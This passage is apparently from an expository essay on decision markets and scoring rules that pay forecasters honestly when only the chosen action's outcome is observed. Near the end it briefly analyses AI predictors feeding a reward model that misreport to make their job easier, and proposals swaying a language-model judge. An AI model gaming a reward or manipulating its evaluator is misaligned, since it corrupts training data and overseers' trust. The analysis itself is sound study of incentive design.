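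One suggested way to set the probabilities is to work backwards from a budget. For each action, the sponsor finds the most it could owe the traders before payments are divided by the action's probability, then divides that amount by the budget. The result is the smallest probability the sponsor can afford to give that action. The remaining probability goes to the action that looks best.

Suppose a market opens at 0.5 for both actions and closes at 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The traders have improved only B's forecast, and under the Brier score the sponsor owes them at most 0.1875, which happens if B fails. With a budget of 1.875, the sponsor has to take B at least 10% of the time. Cutting that to 1% takes a budget of 18.75. The expected bill is 0.0625 in both cases. (The formula gives zero for an action whose forecast hasn't moved, so the sponsor has to add a little probability there to keep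 full support.)

The traders can also owe large sums. If the lottery gives B a 10% chance and B is picked and succeeds, they owe the sponsor a total of 3.125. If the chance is 1%, they owe ten times as much. Someone would have to collect deposits large enough to cover these debts.

In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) avoid the deposits by having traders buy shares. Each share is tied to one action and one outcome. If the lottery picks that action and the outcome occurs, the share pays 1/φ dollars, where φ is the lottery's probability of picking that action. All other shares pay nothing, and the sponsor doesn't refund shares for actions the lottery didn't pick. A trader who moves the prices to a given forecast has the same expected payoff as under the scoring version. Wang and Pfeiffer proved that 1/φ is the only fixed payout per share that achieves this for all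 trades.

The two versions distribute the risk differently. In Wang and Pfeiffer's numerical example, which uses a logarithmic score, both actions start with even odds of success. A trader buys two shares on the first action's success and one on the second action's failure, which moves the forecast chances of success to 0.88 and 0.27. If the lottery selects the second action 10% of the time, the worst possible losses are as follows.

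| Version | Trader's worst loss | Sponsor's worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores divided by probability | 6.20 | 3.80 |
| Shares paying 1/φ | 2.05 | 7.95 |

In the share version, a trader can lose at most the purchase price, however rare the second action becomes. The sponsor bears the remaining risk, and because traders can buy any number of shares, a deposit fixed beforehand may not cover it. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest bringing in outside insurers. The sponsor would give the insurer the money it took for each action's shares, and the insurer would pay back the sum for the action the lottery picked, divided by φ. This is a fair bet on the lottery alone, so the insurer needs no knowledge of the actions, though it would presumably charge a fee. The sponsor could then make bad actions rarer without taking on an open-ended liability.

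### Would anyone go through with it?

Chen and colleagues, who invented the scheme, also raise the main objection to it. To keep the traders honest, the project manager in their example must be willing to hire the slower developer if the lottery selects that developer, which they call "simply not credible behavior". They think decision markets probably need a more credible mechanism before anyone can use them in practice.

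The manager runs the lottery after collecting the forecasts. If it picks the slower developer, hiring that developer can't make the forecasts more accurate, so the manager has a strong incentive to find an excuse and draw again. Forecasters who foresee this will assume the announced probabilities are false.

In the running example, suppose the decision maker announces a 10% chance of taking the worse-looking action and divides the scores by the announced probabilities, but takes that action only one time in ten when the lottery selects it. The real probabilities are then 99% and 1%. An honest forecaster expects a score of about −0.294, and one who reports 0.2 for A expects about −0.240, so lying again gives a higher expected score. This happens whenever the decision maker follows through less than about 64% of the time. When two actions are close, smaller lapses are enough. With success probabilities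 of 0.30 and 0.29, lying still brings a tiny gain if the decision maker follows through 95% of the time, although the resulting mistake lowers the chance of success by only one percentage point.

The objection is much stronger when one of the actions is disastrous. Nobody should release a dangerous pathogen because a random draw selected that action, and few people would believe a promise to do so. But if the decision maker refuses all actions that look disastrous, the forecaster can veto an action by forecasting that it will go badly. Suppose the decision maker runs the 90–10 lottery but excludes any action whose forecast chance of success is below 0.05. The forecaster can report 0.01 for A, which leaves only B, and expect a score of −0.1875 instead of the −0.4375 expected from honest forecasts.

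If the forecaster receives a fixed payment for each action in the lottery, it loses money when an action drops out, but it also gains by overstating a bad action's chance of success to keep it in. For example, if the expected payment is 0.3 per action, a forecaster who knows that an action is certain to fail can report 0.05 for it. This keeps the action in the lottery and reduces the forecaster's payment for accuracy by only 0.0025. Randomising over only the acceptable actions is easier when several forecasters compete, as a later section explains.

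Any probability above zero is enough, so the decision maker can give a terrible action a tiny probability. This reduces the expected harm but increases the payments by the same factor. At one chance in a million, a one-dollar score becomes a million-dollar payment. The incentive then works only if the forecaster believes that the decision maker would take the action if it were selected and that someone would pay.

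A better reply is to remove disastrous actions from the list before asking for forecasts, since the theorem requires positive probability only for the actions that the forecaster is asked about. This works for actions already known to be terrible, but it doesn't help if the decision maker is asking in order to find out which actions are terrible.

The decision maker also has to know the exact probability of the action taken, because the score divides by it. A board that debates and then votes has no such number, and neither does a manager who "usually" follows the forecasts. They would have to make the final choice by a random draw with known probabilities instead of by judgement.

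Chen and colleagues note that the decision maker needn't announce a rule in advance. A board can read the forecasts, argue about them, settle on any probabilities it likes as long as none is zero, and then draw an action at random using them. Forecasters don't need to know the probabilities either. Wang and Pfeiffer make the same point about traders, who need only trust that every action has some chance of being chosen.

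A genuinely random lottery can even correct for a hidden common cause, such as the ministers' private hospital figures. If the ministers use the figures only to set the lottery's probabilities, and divide the scores by those probabilities, the figures no longer distort the comparison between policies, and honest forecasts describe what each policy would do.

### Training a forecaster on rare actions

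A human expert can read the rules, work out that lying won't raise their expected score, and be honest from the start, but a forecasting model that learns from its scores can only be changed by the scores computed during training. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of being taken at each decision and training includes 100,000 decisions, there is about a 90% chance that the action is never taken. The model's training is then the same as if the decision maker had excluded the action, even though the decision rule gave it some probability. Developers would have to take rare actions often enough to score the forecasts for them, at least in training, where a simulated disaster may be harmless. Honesty learned in simulation might not carry over to real decisions.

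Even the actions that are taken give noisy feedback. In the running example with a 90–10 lottery, the honest forecaster's divided score has a standard deviation of about 0.84, against 0.07 for the undivided one, while reporting 0.2 for A lowers the expected score by only 0.09 per decision. If an honest forecaster and a lying one each made 100 forecasts, the liar would have the higher average score roughly 30% of the time. The same noise affects a decision maker choosing the better of two human forecasters by their results. It averages out over thousands of decisions, so a dozen are too few to judge by.

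### Where the objections lose force

The lottery is most practical when decisions are low-stakes, frequent and easy to reverse. An online shop that chooses between two page layouts for each visitor can show 10% of them the layout it expects to do worse and lose very little. It can draw by computer, so it knows the exact probabilities and has no chance to back out of an unwelcome result. The payments average out over thousands of visitors, and if a layout turns out to be terrible, the shop can withdraw it the same afternoon. Small research grants, advertising slots and the order in which an office tries out new software have some of these features. A later section describes field trials with random selection.

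The choice of a chief executive has none of these features. It happens once in several years, the wrong person can do lasting harm, and a board would have trouble justifying to shareholders that it had chosen the second-best candidate by lottery. Decisions about war or the release of a dangerous technology differ even more from the shop's situation.

A shop that shows both layouts to thousands of visitors will soon learn from its own sales which is better, without needing forecasts. Paying for honest forecasts makes most sense where some random choice is tolerable but trial and error is slow. One plausible case is a foundation with 500 proposals for small grants whose results will take three years to appear. If it plans to fund mainly the most promising proposals and pick a few of the others by lottery, it can get honest forecasts for all 500 before it spends any money on grants.

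## Correcting for difficulty and replacing the missing outcomes

A decision maker who insists on always taking the action that looks best can't use the lottery, but can still change what the payment measures. One option is to correct the score for how hard the outcome is to predict, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict. Another is to pay the forecaster for predicting something the decision maker can observe even for rejected actions, instead of the outcome.

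### Taking difficulty out of the score

An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −p(1 − p), and the forecaster gains by lying about A only because this score is higher for B. If the decision maker could add p(1 − p) back, a forecast of f would have an expected score of −(f − p)², which is zero for an honest forecast of any action. The decision maker doesn't know p, but Boeken and colleagues propose estimating p(1 − p) from the outcomes. This works only if the decision maker acts several times on one forecast, as a retailer does when it changes the layout of fifty shops based on the same forecast.

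Suppose the decision maker makes n decisions and takes action a in n_a of them. Write f_a for the forecast for that action, p_a for its true probability of success, and p̂_a for the share of the n_a attempts that succeeded. The forecaster's penalty is the average over all n decisions of

(p̂_a − f_a)² − p̂_a(1 − p̂_a)/(n_a − 1).

The first term compares the forecast with the observed success rate. Used alone, it would penalize even an honest forecaster, because the observed rate differs from the true one by chance, which adds p_a(1 − p_a)/n_a to the expected penalty. With ten outcomes, an honest forecaster would lose 0.025 on A and about 0.019 on B, so steering would still earn a tenth of the old reward. The second term is an unbiased estimate of this excess, so subtracting it leaves an expected penalty of (p_a − f_a)².

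With a single outcome, the success rate is 0 or 1 and the second term becomes zero divided by zero. No other formula would work either, because the expected value of any payment based on one success or failure is a straight line in p, whereas the squared gap contains p². Two outcomes are enough, and the penalty then simplifies to the product of the two errors, (y₁ − f)(y₂ − f), where each y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The table shows this penalty for an honest forecast of the action taken.

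| Two attempts | Penalty if A is taken | Probability | Penalty if B is taken | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| One succeeds | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.1875 | 0.375 |
| Both fail | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Average | 0 | | 0 | |

A forecaster who reports 0.2 for A gets B taken and faces penalties that average zero, the same as for an honest report, so the forecaster no longer gains from the lie but doesn't lose from it either. Overstating B at 0.51 to get it taken would bring an average penalty of (0.51 − 0.25)², or about 0.068.

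Unlike the success bonus, this penalty doesn't require the decision maker to follow a known rule. Under the threshold rule described earlier, the forecaster gained by reporting 0.4 for both actions, but that report now incurs a penalty of 0.0225. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it concerns scores calculated from one outcome at a time. Boeken and colleagues don't need to assume forecast-invariance here, only that some forecast is accurate for the actions it leads to.

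Honesty and the lie about A still earn the same expected score, which is a weakness. A forecaster with a few shares in the company that supplies B has a reason to lie, and the score doesn't discourage it. The decision maker can break the tie by adding a bonus for success. Because the score now ignores difficulty, the bonus needn't be a full point. Any positive amount makes a forecaster with no outside interests prefer A, but for other forecasters the bonus has to outweigh those interests.

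If the decision rule has full support, honesty is strictly best for every action. In the 90–10 lottery, a forecaster who reports 0.2 for A makes A look like the worse action, so the decision maker takes it 10% of the time and the lie lowers the forecaster's score by 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 on average. Dividing the scores by the action probabilities gave a loss of 0.09, but the decision maker had to know those probabilities. Here the decision maker only has to count outcomes, which would suit a board that votes. However, there can easily be too few outcomes to count, since in ten decisions an action with a 10% chance is taken twice or more only about 26% of the time.

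The outcomes also have to be independent. If the fifty shops share one economy, they will tend to do well or badly together, and their results will look less random than they are. With a correlation of c between any two outcomes, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of c × p(1 − p), so a fraction c of the reward for steering returns. If all the shops succeed or fail together, the formula gives the ordinary Brier penalty, however many shops there are. A single national policy has only one outcome, so the method can't be used.

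### Auditing the forecaster

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also arrives at a payment that depends only on the gap between the forecast and the true probability. In this model, a forecast can change the probability of the event, and the user can audit the forecaster, for instance by demanding a bank's internal documents. The expected fine grows with the gap.

Adding such a fine to a strictly proper score doesn't restore honesty, however large the fine is. For small errors the fine, like the Brier penalty, is too small to offset the gain from making the event more predictable. Suppose the event's probability starts at 0.75 and moves halfway towards whatever the forecaster announces. Under the Brier score with a fine equal to the squared error, Chan's formula gives 0.875 as the best announcement. A fine ten times as large lowers it to 0.7625. Paying a flat fee,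 with the fine as the only deduction, does restore honesty.

Chan's model has no choice between actions, but the same problem appears under the max rule. Suppose an auditor fines the forecaster c times the squared error on both forecasts, in addition to the Brier score for the action taken. In the running example, c has to exceed about 1.6 to deter every lie. If the actions' success probabilities are 0.30 and 0.29, c has to exceed about 81. If the forecaster receives a flat fee instead of the Brier score, any positive fine makes honesty strictly best for both the chosen and the rejected action.

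This is a strong result, but it assumes an auditor who can tell how wrong a forecast is without seeing the outcome. Chan concedes that this amounts to assuming knowledge of the true probability, and that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. An analyst who prepares a misleading spreadsheet before announcing a misleading forecast might pass the audit. Chan also finds it unclear how to impose the fine on an algorithmic system.

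### Predicting a signal instead of the outcome

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) replaces the outcome with a proxy, which is evidence correlated with success and available before the decision. In its example, a company is choosing which of two product lines to produce. The decision maker has a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, about one of them. The forecasters, who have signals of their own, take turns reporting the probability that the decision maker's signal is favourable. The decision maker scores each report against that signal, pays for improvements on the previous report, and then chooses the product line that the forecasts and the signal together support.

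The payment depends on neither the decision nor its result, so the forecasters can't gain by steering the decision. But the decision maker has to convert their reports, which are probabilities of a favourable signal, into probabilities of success. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. A forecaster who gives an action probability q of success should therefore report 1/3 + q/3. In the running example, the honest reports are 0.5 for A and about 0.417 for B, which the decision maker converts back to 0.5 and 0.25.

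(Wang and Pfeiffer's worked example seems to skip this step. A forecaster with one favourable signal reports 0.67, which is the chance that the product succeeds. The chance that the decision maker's signal is also favourable is 5/9, or about 0.56.)

A proxy that is only loosely related to the outcome gives forecasters a weak incentive to be honest. A forecaster who claims that A has a 0.2 chance of success has to report 0.4 for the signal instead of 0.5, which lowers the expected score by 0.01 if the signal concerns A. The same lie would lower it by 0.09 if the forecast were scored against A's actual outcome. The forecasters also must not know which product the signal concerns, since they could then misreport the forecast for the other one without penalty. In effect, the decision maker chooses at random which forecast to test, and this never requires launching the worse product.

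Wang and Pfeiffer assume that all the signals are equally reliable and, given a product's true quality, independent of each other. A biased proxy leads to bad decisions even if every forecaster predicts it correctly. Suppose the signal about A comes from a pessimistic consultant, who reports favourably half the time when A would succeed and one time in six when it would fail. The forecasters correctly put the chance of a favourable signal at 1/3. A decision maker who doesn't know about the bias calculates from this that A has no chance of success, and takes B.

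The decision maker can cheat as well. Nobody else sees the signal, so a decision maker who wants to save money can misstate it after reading the forecasts. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that this doesn't happen.

They also offer two versions for a decision maker with no signal. In one, an adviser receives a share of the decision maker's profit and supplies the signal that the others predict. In the other, two people report their signals and earn a reward for agreeing, with a correction based on earlier tasks so that they can't profit by always giving the same answer. Both versions fail if the person supplying the signal passes it to the forecasters, who can then predict it perfectly and collect the largest rewards without revealing what they know about the products.

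Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the first version with three learning forecasters and two actions. After about 5 million rounds, the decisions were as good as those of a statistical model with access to everyone's signals. During this training, the simulated decision maker learned how the signals related to outcomes by choosing actions at random and seeing the results. A real decision maker would need past cases or prior knowledge to know this without experimenting.

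### Letting later forecasters settle the score

If nobody holds a suitable signal, the forecasts of better-informed people can take its place. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays forecasters without ever looking at an outcome. The forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report once. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability. Most forecasters then receive

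r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)),

where q is their own forecast, q′ is the one before it and r is the final one. This is their improvement in the logarithmic score, averaged as if the final forecast were the true probability. The last k forecasters get a flat fee.

A decision maker could run one such market for each action. The forecasts for B would then be settled the same way whether or not anyone took B, and the decision maker could follow the max rule.

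The final forecaster has seen the earlier reports, so an earlier forecaster may earn more by exaggerating and pulling the final forecast in the same direction. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by having at least k people, each with independent information, report between that forecaster and the final one. Their evidence gradually shrinks the effect of the exaggeration. If every forecaster has a yes-or-no signal that is right two times in three, then by the paper's formula six later forecasters are enough to make honesty strictly best, provided that everyone else is honest.

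That result also assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) considered such markets for a system of group reasoning and concluded that they aren't truthful without this assumption. This is because a forecaster does best by reporting the final forecast they expect. Suppose someone believes that B has a 0.25 chance, but expects later forecasters to be swayed by fashion and settle on 0.4. Since no outcome will ever prove those forecasters wrong, this person should report 0.4.

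Honesty is also only one of the equilibria. If all the forecasters repeat the same number, they all score zero because nobody improves on an earlier report, so they earn less than they would by being honest. But they could also all report the probability of failure as the probability of success. The market would then show 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, the decision maker would take B, and if the markets had opened at even odds, the forecasters would earn as much as honest ones. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such equilibria less plausible. A more ordinary danger is a trader who enters early and controls several of the later accounts. If the decision maker has k trusted experts, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest letting those experts report last.

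The independent later reports are essential to this design. Settling an ordinary market at its own last price is much harder to defend, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble with no fundamental value. The review describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices. The market's accuracy is not evidence that settling this way works, because the traders had expected to be paid on the real results.

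### Keeping forecasters away from the answer key

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes a general design rule called settlement factorization, under which a report may influence the answer key used to pay its author only through the decision. For ordinary proper scoring to work, the report also must not change the probabilities of the possible answers, even through the decision. The Brier score under the max rule does not meet this second condition, because the forecaster chooses which action's outcome becomes the answer key.

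Della Penna treats random choice, proxies and rival forecasters as interchangeable ways to supply a better key. Each can serve that purpose, but they differ in their drawbacks and in how strongly they reward honesty. Factorization protects that reward from people who tamper with the key, but it doesn't create the reward.

Tampering is a practical concern when a language model judges the work. Suppose a model reads a supplier's proposal, helps to choose the supplier and later decides whether the project succeeded, with the proposal still in view. A persuasive proposal may then make a verdict of success more likely. Della Penna measures this leakage by ε, the largest difference it makes to the probability of any verdict, compared with a clean key. If the verdict can change the payment by at most L, leakage reduces the advantage of honesty over any given lie by at most 2Lε. Half of this bound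 comes from influencing the evaluator and half from pandering to a bias the evaluator already has.

With the Brier score, L is at most 1. If the key is the true outcome, the lie about A lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.09, so the forecaster still does worse by lying as long as ε is below 0.045. If the key is Wang and Pfeiffer's signal about A, the lie lowers the expected score by only 0.01, and the limit on ε falls to 0.005.

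Larger payments can outweigh a forecaster's outside interest in the decision, but they can't fix leakage, because the gains from tampering grow in proportion to the payments. The decision maker can instead settle a randomly chosen share of cases with a clean but expensive key. If ε is 0.1 and honesty is worth 0.09, that share has to be more than 55%. The forecaster must also have no way to predict or influence which cases are chosen.

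Small lies are the hardest to rule out, because under the Brier score they lower the forecaster's expected score very little, even with a perfect key. If ε is only 0.005, Della Penna's bound still allows profitable misreports of up to 0.1, which is enough to reverse the order of two actions whose prospects are close.

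## Setting forecasters against each other in a zero-sum contest

Boeken and colleagues needed several outcomes of the same action to correct a score for difficulty, because they had to estimate p(1 − p) from the results. A second forecaster makes the estimate unnecessary. If two forecasters answer the same question, the uncertainty of the outcome adds the same p(1 − p) to each one's expected Brier score, so subtracting one score from the other removes it, even with a single outcome. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, built a payment scheme on this subtraction and proved that the scheme always leads a decision maker to the best action. It needs no lottery, and the scoring rule doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good.

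The proofs and everything below rely on the strong assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and therefore agree. A later section covers what happens when forecasters have different information or work together.

### Subtracting a rival's score

Each forecaster reports a probability of success for every action. The decision maker takes one action, sees the outcome o, and pays forecaster i

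s(r_i, o) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ s(r_j, o),

where n is the number of forecasters, r_i is forecaster i's report for the action taken, and the sum runs over all the other forecasters j. The score s can be any strictly proper score that treats the outcomes alike, such as the Brier score. Each forecaster thus receives their own score minus the average score of the others. The payments always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum score.

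With two forecasters and the Brier score, the first one expects

(r_2 − p)² − (r_1 − p)²,

where p is the true probability for the action taken. Only the two errors are left. The more accurate forecaster gains the same amount whether the action is easy or hard to predict.

Suppose the first forecaster reports 0.5 for A, the second reports 0.2, and the decision maker takes A. The first forecaster gains 0.39 if A succeeds and loses 0.21 if it fails, so an honest forecaster can lose money on a single decision. If the true probability of success is 0.5, the first forecaster gains 0.09 on average.

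When both forecasters are honest, switching from A to the more predictable B raises both Brier scores by 0.0625 on average, but subtracting one score from the other cancels the gain. A forecaster also has no reason to make the outcome less predictable, since that would lower both scores equally.

The subtraction cancels only changes that affect all the forecasters alike. The scheme is meant for forecasters who can influence the outcome only through their reports. If a forecaster can also influence it directly, for instance by working on the project, and the rival reports 0.5 for A, the forecaster can report 0.6 and then make sure that A succeeds, which earns 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

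Forecasters who agree expect to earn nothing, so the decision maker may have to pay them a fixed fee to take part. The fee doesn't affect their incentives. Hudson also allows an extra payment based on the other forecasters' reports, which a forecaster can't change, but sets this payment to zero in the proofs.

### Believing the most favourable forecast

When forecasters disagree, the decision maker needs a rule for combining their reports. The first version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposed the optimistic rule, under which the decision maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gave for it and takes the action that looks best. If one forecaster reports 0.5 for action A and the other reports 0.2, the decision maker uses 0.5.

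The table shows what one forecaster can gain by correcting a lie that both have told.

| Both report | Action taken | One forecaster's correction | Action taken after it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for A, 0.25 for B | B | 0.5 for A | A | 0.09 |
| 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B | B | 0.25 for B | B | 0.1225 |
| 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B | A | 0.25 for B | A | 0 |

In the first row, both forecasters tell the lie that paid a lone forecaster. Either can now report 0.5 for A, which leads to A being taken and exposes the other's error. In the second row, both exaggerate B's chances. If one reports the true 0.25 instead, B is still taken because the rival's 0.6 makes it look best, and the rival loses money on that forecast.

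In the third row, both forecasters understate B, and neither gains by correcting the number because the decision maker takes A anyway. The scheme is therefore only quasi-strictly proper. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the forecasts are observationally correct (correct for the action taken) but may not be counterfactually correct (correct for the other actions).

### The proof

An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. Hudson proved that with two or more forecasters, in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and every forecaster gives an honest forecast for that action. The proof works as follows in the running example.

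In any equilibrium, every forecaster expects a score of exactly zero. Whatever the others report, a forecaster can expect at least zero by reporting honestly about every action, because an honest forecaster makes no error on whichever action the decision maker takes. So no forecaster expects less than zero in equilibrium, and since the scores add up to zero, none can expect more.

It follows that no forecast in an equilibrium can be above 0.5, the true probability for A. If one were, the decision maker would take an action whose most favourable forecast was above 0.5. That forecast would be false, because no action has more than a 0.5 chance of success. Any other forecaster could then report the true probability for that action. The decision maker would still take the action because of the exaggerated forecast, and the honest forecaster would expect a positive score, which the previous step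 ruled out.

Nor can anyone understate A. If someone did, another forecaster could report 0.5 for it. No other action looks better than that, so the decision maker would take A, and the honest forecaster would again expect a positive score. All the forecasters must therefore report 0.5 for A, and the decision maker takes it. (Hudson assumes a fixed way of breaking ties, which covers forecasts of exactly 0.5 for other actions.)

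Honest reporting by everyone is one of these equilibria, since no forecaster can expect to score above zero against rivals who make no errors. The theorem doesn't show how forecasters would reach an equilibrium. Hudson sets that question aside, arguing that honesty is always an equilibrium.

The argument also works with more than two outcomes. The decision maker must be able to rank any two forecasts, but needn't put a number on how good each outcome is. This is the main advantage over the success bonus, where the payment has to reflect what the decision maker wants. For example, a health ministry could compare policies first by the chance that hospitals overflow and then by cost. It wouldn't have to put a price in euros on an overflowing hospital, and the forecasters' scores would depend only on accuracy.

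### An intensive care unit

In Hudson's hospital example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the unit asks for a single number, no accurate answer exists, as in the social distancing example. The forecast with the highest expected Brier score is exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care and has an expected score of −0.13. A forecast just above 70% would bring extra care, but its expected score would be about −0.41.

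Asking one forecaster for two conditional forecasts doesn't help by itself. If both forecasts are honest, the unit gives extra care and the forecaster's expected score is −0.16. Suppose the forecaster instead claims that more than 90% of patients who get extra care die. The unit then withholds it, more patients die, and the honest forecast of 90% without care gives the forecaster a better expected score of −0.09.

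Suppose the second forecaster reports the true death rate with extra care, 20%, while the first claims that it would be 95%. Under the optimistic rule, the unit believes the 20% forecast and provides the care. The honest forecaster then expects to gain (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.5625 from the other.

### The difference a live rival makes

The market mechanism described earlier also subtracts someone else's score, but traders could still profit by steering the decision because the subtracted score is for an earlier estimate that nobody can revise.

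Suppose a rival forecaster reports that market's numbers, 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. The market trader got B taken by lowering A to 0.2, but this fails in the contest because the rival's 0.5 for A still counts. A forecaster can get B taken only by reporting more than 0.5 for it, which is further from the true 0.25 than the rival's 0.1 is.

In the other example, the market showed 0.8 and 0.3 for two actions whose true probabilities were 0.8 and 0.75, and a trader raised the second estimate to 0.81. In the contest, a forecaster who reports 0.3 for the second action would lose about 0.199 on average to a rival who reports 0.81, and so has a reason to report something closer to 0.75 from the start. The market could also get stuck at 0.81, because correcting the estimate changed the decision. If both forecasters in the contest report 0.81, either can gain 0.0036 on average by reporting 0.75 instead,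 since the other's 0.81 means the second action is still chosen.

The rival also protects against outside interests. Under the correction for difficulty, a forecaster with shares in B's supplier could get B taken by understating A, without lowering its expected score. In the contest, an honest rival's report keeps A ahead, so this forecaster would have to report about 0.51 for B to get it taken, and would expect to lose 0.0676. A large enough shareholding would still make that worthwhile.

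### Gloomy forecasts that nobody tests

Judging each action by its least favourable forecast can keep a decision maker taking the worse action, even though this rule may look less reckless than believing the most favourable forecast. Suppose both forecasters report 0.2 for A, when its true chance is 0.5. If one of them switches to 0.5, the decision maker still uses 0.2 and takes B. Neither forecaster can gain by telling the truth, so the decision maker keeps taking B, even though A is better.

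If a forecast for an action is pessimistic enough, the action isn't taken and the forecast is never tested. This problem also arises with logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running an internal market among trading programs. Suppose an agent uses such a market to choose between taking five dollars and taking ten. One trader holds most of the wealth and spends it on conditional bets that make taking the ten look worthless and taking the five look worth five. The agent takes the five. The trader's bets on the five were accurate, and its bets on the ten are void because the agent didn't take it, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time.

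The agent could avoid this problem by occasionally taking each option at random, as in the lottery, but it would then sometimes take bad options. If it judged each option by the most favourable bid, one trader who valued the ten correctly would be enough, however small that trader's budget.

An optimistic decision maker must commit to acting on the more favorable forecast, but may not want to follow through. Hudson admits that if the forecasts conflict, a decision maker may be unwilling to throw away half of the information. If one forecaster gives a new reactor design a 0.9 chance of running safely and the other gives it 0.1, few boards would act on the 0.9. In equilibrium the forecasters never disagree about the best action, so the board doesn't face this choice. But the forecasters' incentives depend on what they think the board would do if they did disagree.

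### Averaging the forecasts

A less drastic rule is to average the forecasts for each action and take the action with the best average. Hudson proved that this also works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a condition called independence, which means that mixing two forecasts with the same third forecast in the same proportion doesn't reverse the decision maker's preference between them. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this condition, and so does the ministry that compares policies first by hospital overflow and then by cost.

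The condition is needed because averaging mixes forecasts. Someone who only wants a predictable result violates it. They would like forecasts of 0 and 1 equally well, but the average is 0.5, which makes the result as unpredictable as possible.

In the running example, if both forecasters report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, one of them can raise its report for A to 0.5. The average for A rises to 0.35, so the decision maker takes A, and that forecaster gains 0.09, as under the optimistic rule.

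Exaggeration is harder to expose when the decision maker averages the reports. Suppose both forecasters report 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. If one switches to the true 0.25 for B, the average for B falls to 0.425, the decision maker takes A, and the forecaster gains nothing. To profit, the forecaster also has to lie about A, understating it enough to keep B in front. If it reports 0 for A and 0.25 for B, the averages are 0.25 and 0.425, the decision maker takes B, and the forecaster gains 0.1225, so the shared exaggeration can't last.

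With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail completely. Suppose A's true chance is 0.9 and B's is 0.6, and all three forecasters report 0 for A and 0.6 for B. If one of them switches to 0.9 for A, the average for A rises only to 0.3. Even if that forecaster also reports 0 for B, the average for B is still 0.4. No single forecaster can get A taken, so the worse action, B, is still chosen. In the running example, this can happen with five forecasters.

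Two of the three forecasters could escape this equilibrium by acting together. If both reported 0.9 for A and 0 for B, the averages would be 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, and both would gain while the third lost. Hudson showed that averaging works for any number of forecasters if one counts only strong equilibria, in which no group of forecasters can change their reports together so that every member gains. Coordination among forecasters can therefore help the decision maker, at least when they coordinate against a liar.

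Another remedy is to pick one forecaster at random and take the action that this person's forecasts favour. Hudson proved that this works for any number of forecasters. If two forecasters both report 0.2 for A, one who switches to 0.5 has an even chance of being picked, and so expects to gain 0.045. In equilibrium, everyone's forecasts favour the same action, so the random draw never affects which action is taken.

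The 2024 version also includes a compromise that usually averages all the forecasts but occasionally leaves out one forecaster, and claims that it works for any number of forecasters. This seems wrong. Suppose six forecasters in the running example all report 0 for A and 0.25 for B. Even if the decision maker leaves out one, a forecaster who wants A taken faces four others who report 0.25 for B, and would have to report more than 1 for A to outweigh them. Occasionally listening to only one forecaster would solve this problem. The published 2025 version omits the compromise.

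### Forecasts for the actions nobody takes

A decision maker who only wants to choose well can ignore the forecasts for rejected actions, but Hudson describes a case where they are needed. Developers often train an AI system with a reward model, a second model that rates the system's output. The reward model can rate several versions of a written answer, but a system acting in the physical world can take only one of the actions it proposes, so the reward model has to rate the others by their predicted outcomes. If the predictor misreports to make its own job easier, the developers train the system to propose predictable actions instead of good ones. Even a quasi-strictly proper scheme isn't enough, because the forecasts for untaken actions also become training data.

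The contest puts some limit on lies about rejected actions. If a forecaster's number for a rejected action is far enough from the truth, a rival can gain by exaggerating that action's chance just enough to get it taken. Suppose A's chance is 0.5, B's is 0.45, and one forecaster reports 0.3 for B. The rival can report 0.51 for B and expect to gain 0.15² − 0.06² = 0.0189. Under the Brier score, a rival can exploit any forecast for B below 0.4 in this way, so an action nearly as good as the best one gets a nearly accurate forecast.

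The limit is weaker when the rejected action is much worse. In the running example, a rival would have to report more than 0.5 for B, which is more than 0.25 away from the truth. No understatement of B is that large, so under the Brier score a rival cannot profit even from a forecast of zero. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more severely, so a rival can profit from any forecast for B below about 0.08.

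A rare and very valuable outcome can also tighten the limit. Suppose an ordinary success is worth 1 to the decision maker, and a spectacular one is worth 1,000 but has no real chance of happening. A forecaster can make B look better than A by shifting 0.0003 of probability to the spectacular success and otherwise reporting the truth. Such a small error barely lowers the forecaster's score, so a rival who misstates B by much more than that can be beaten.

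### Taking the action that forecasters dispute

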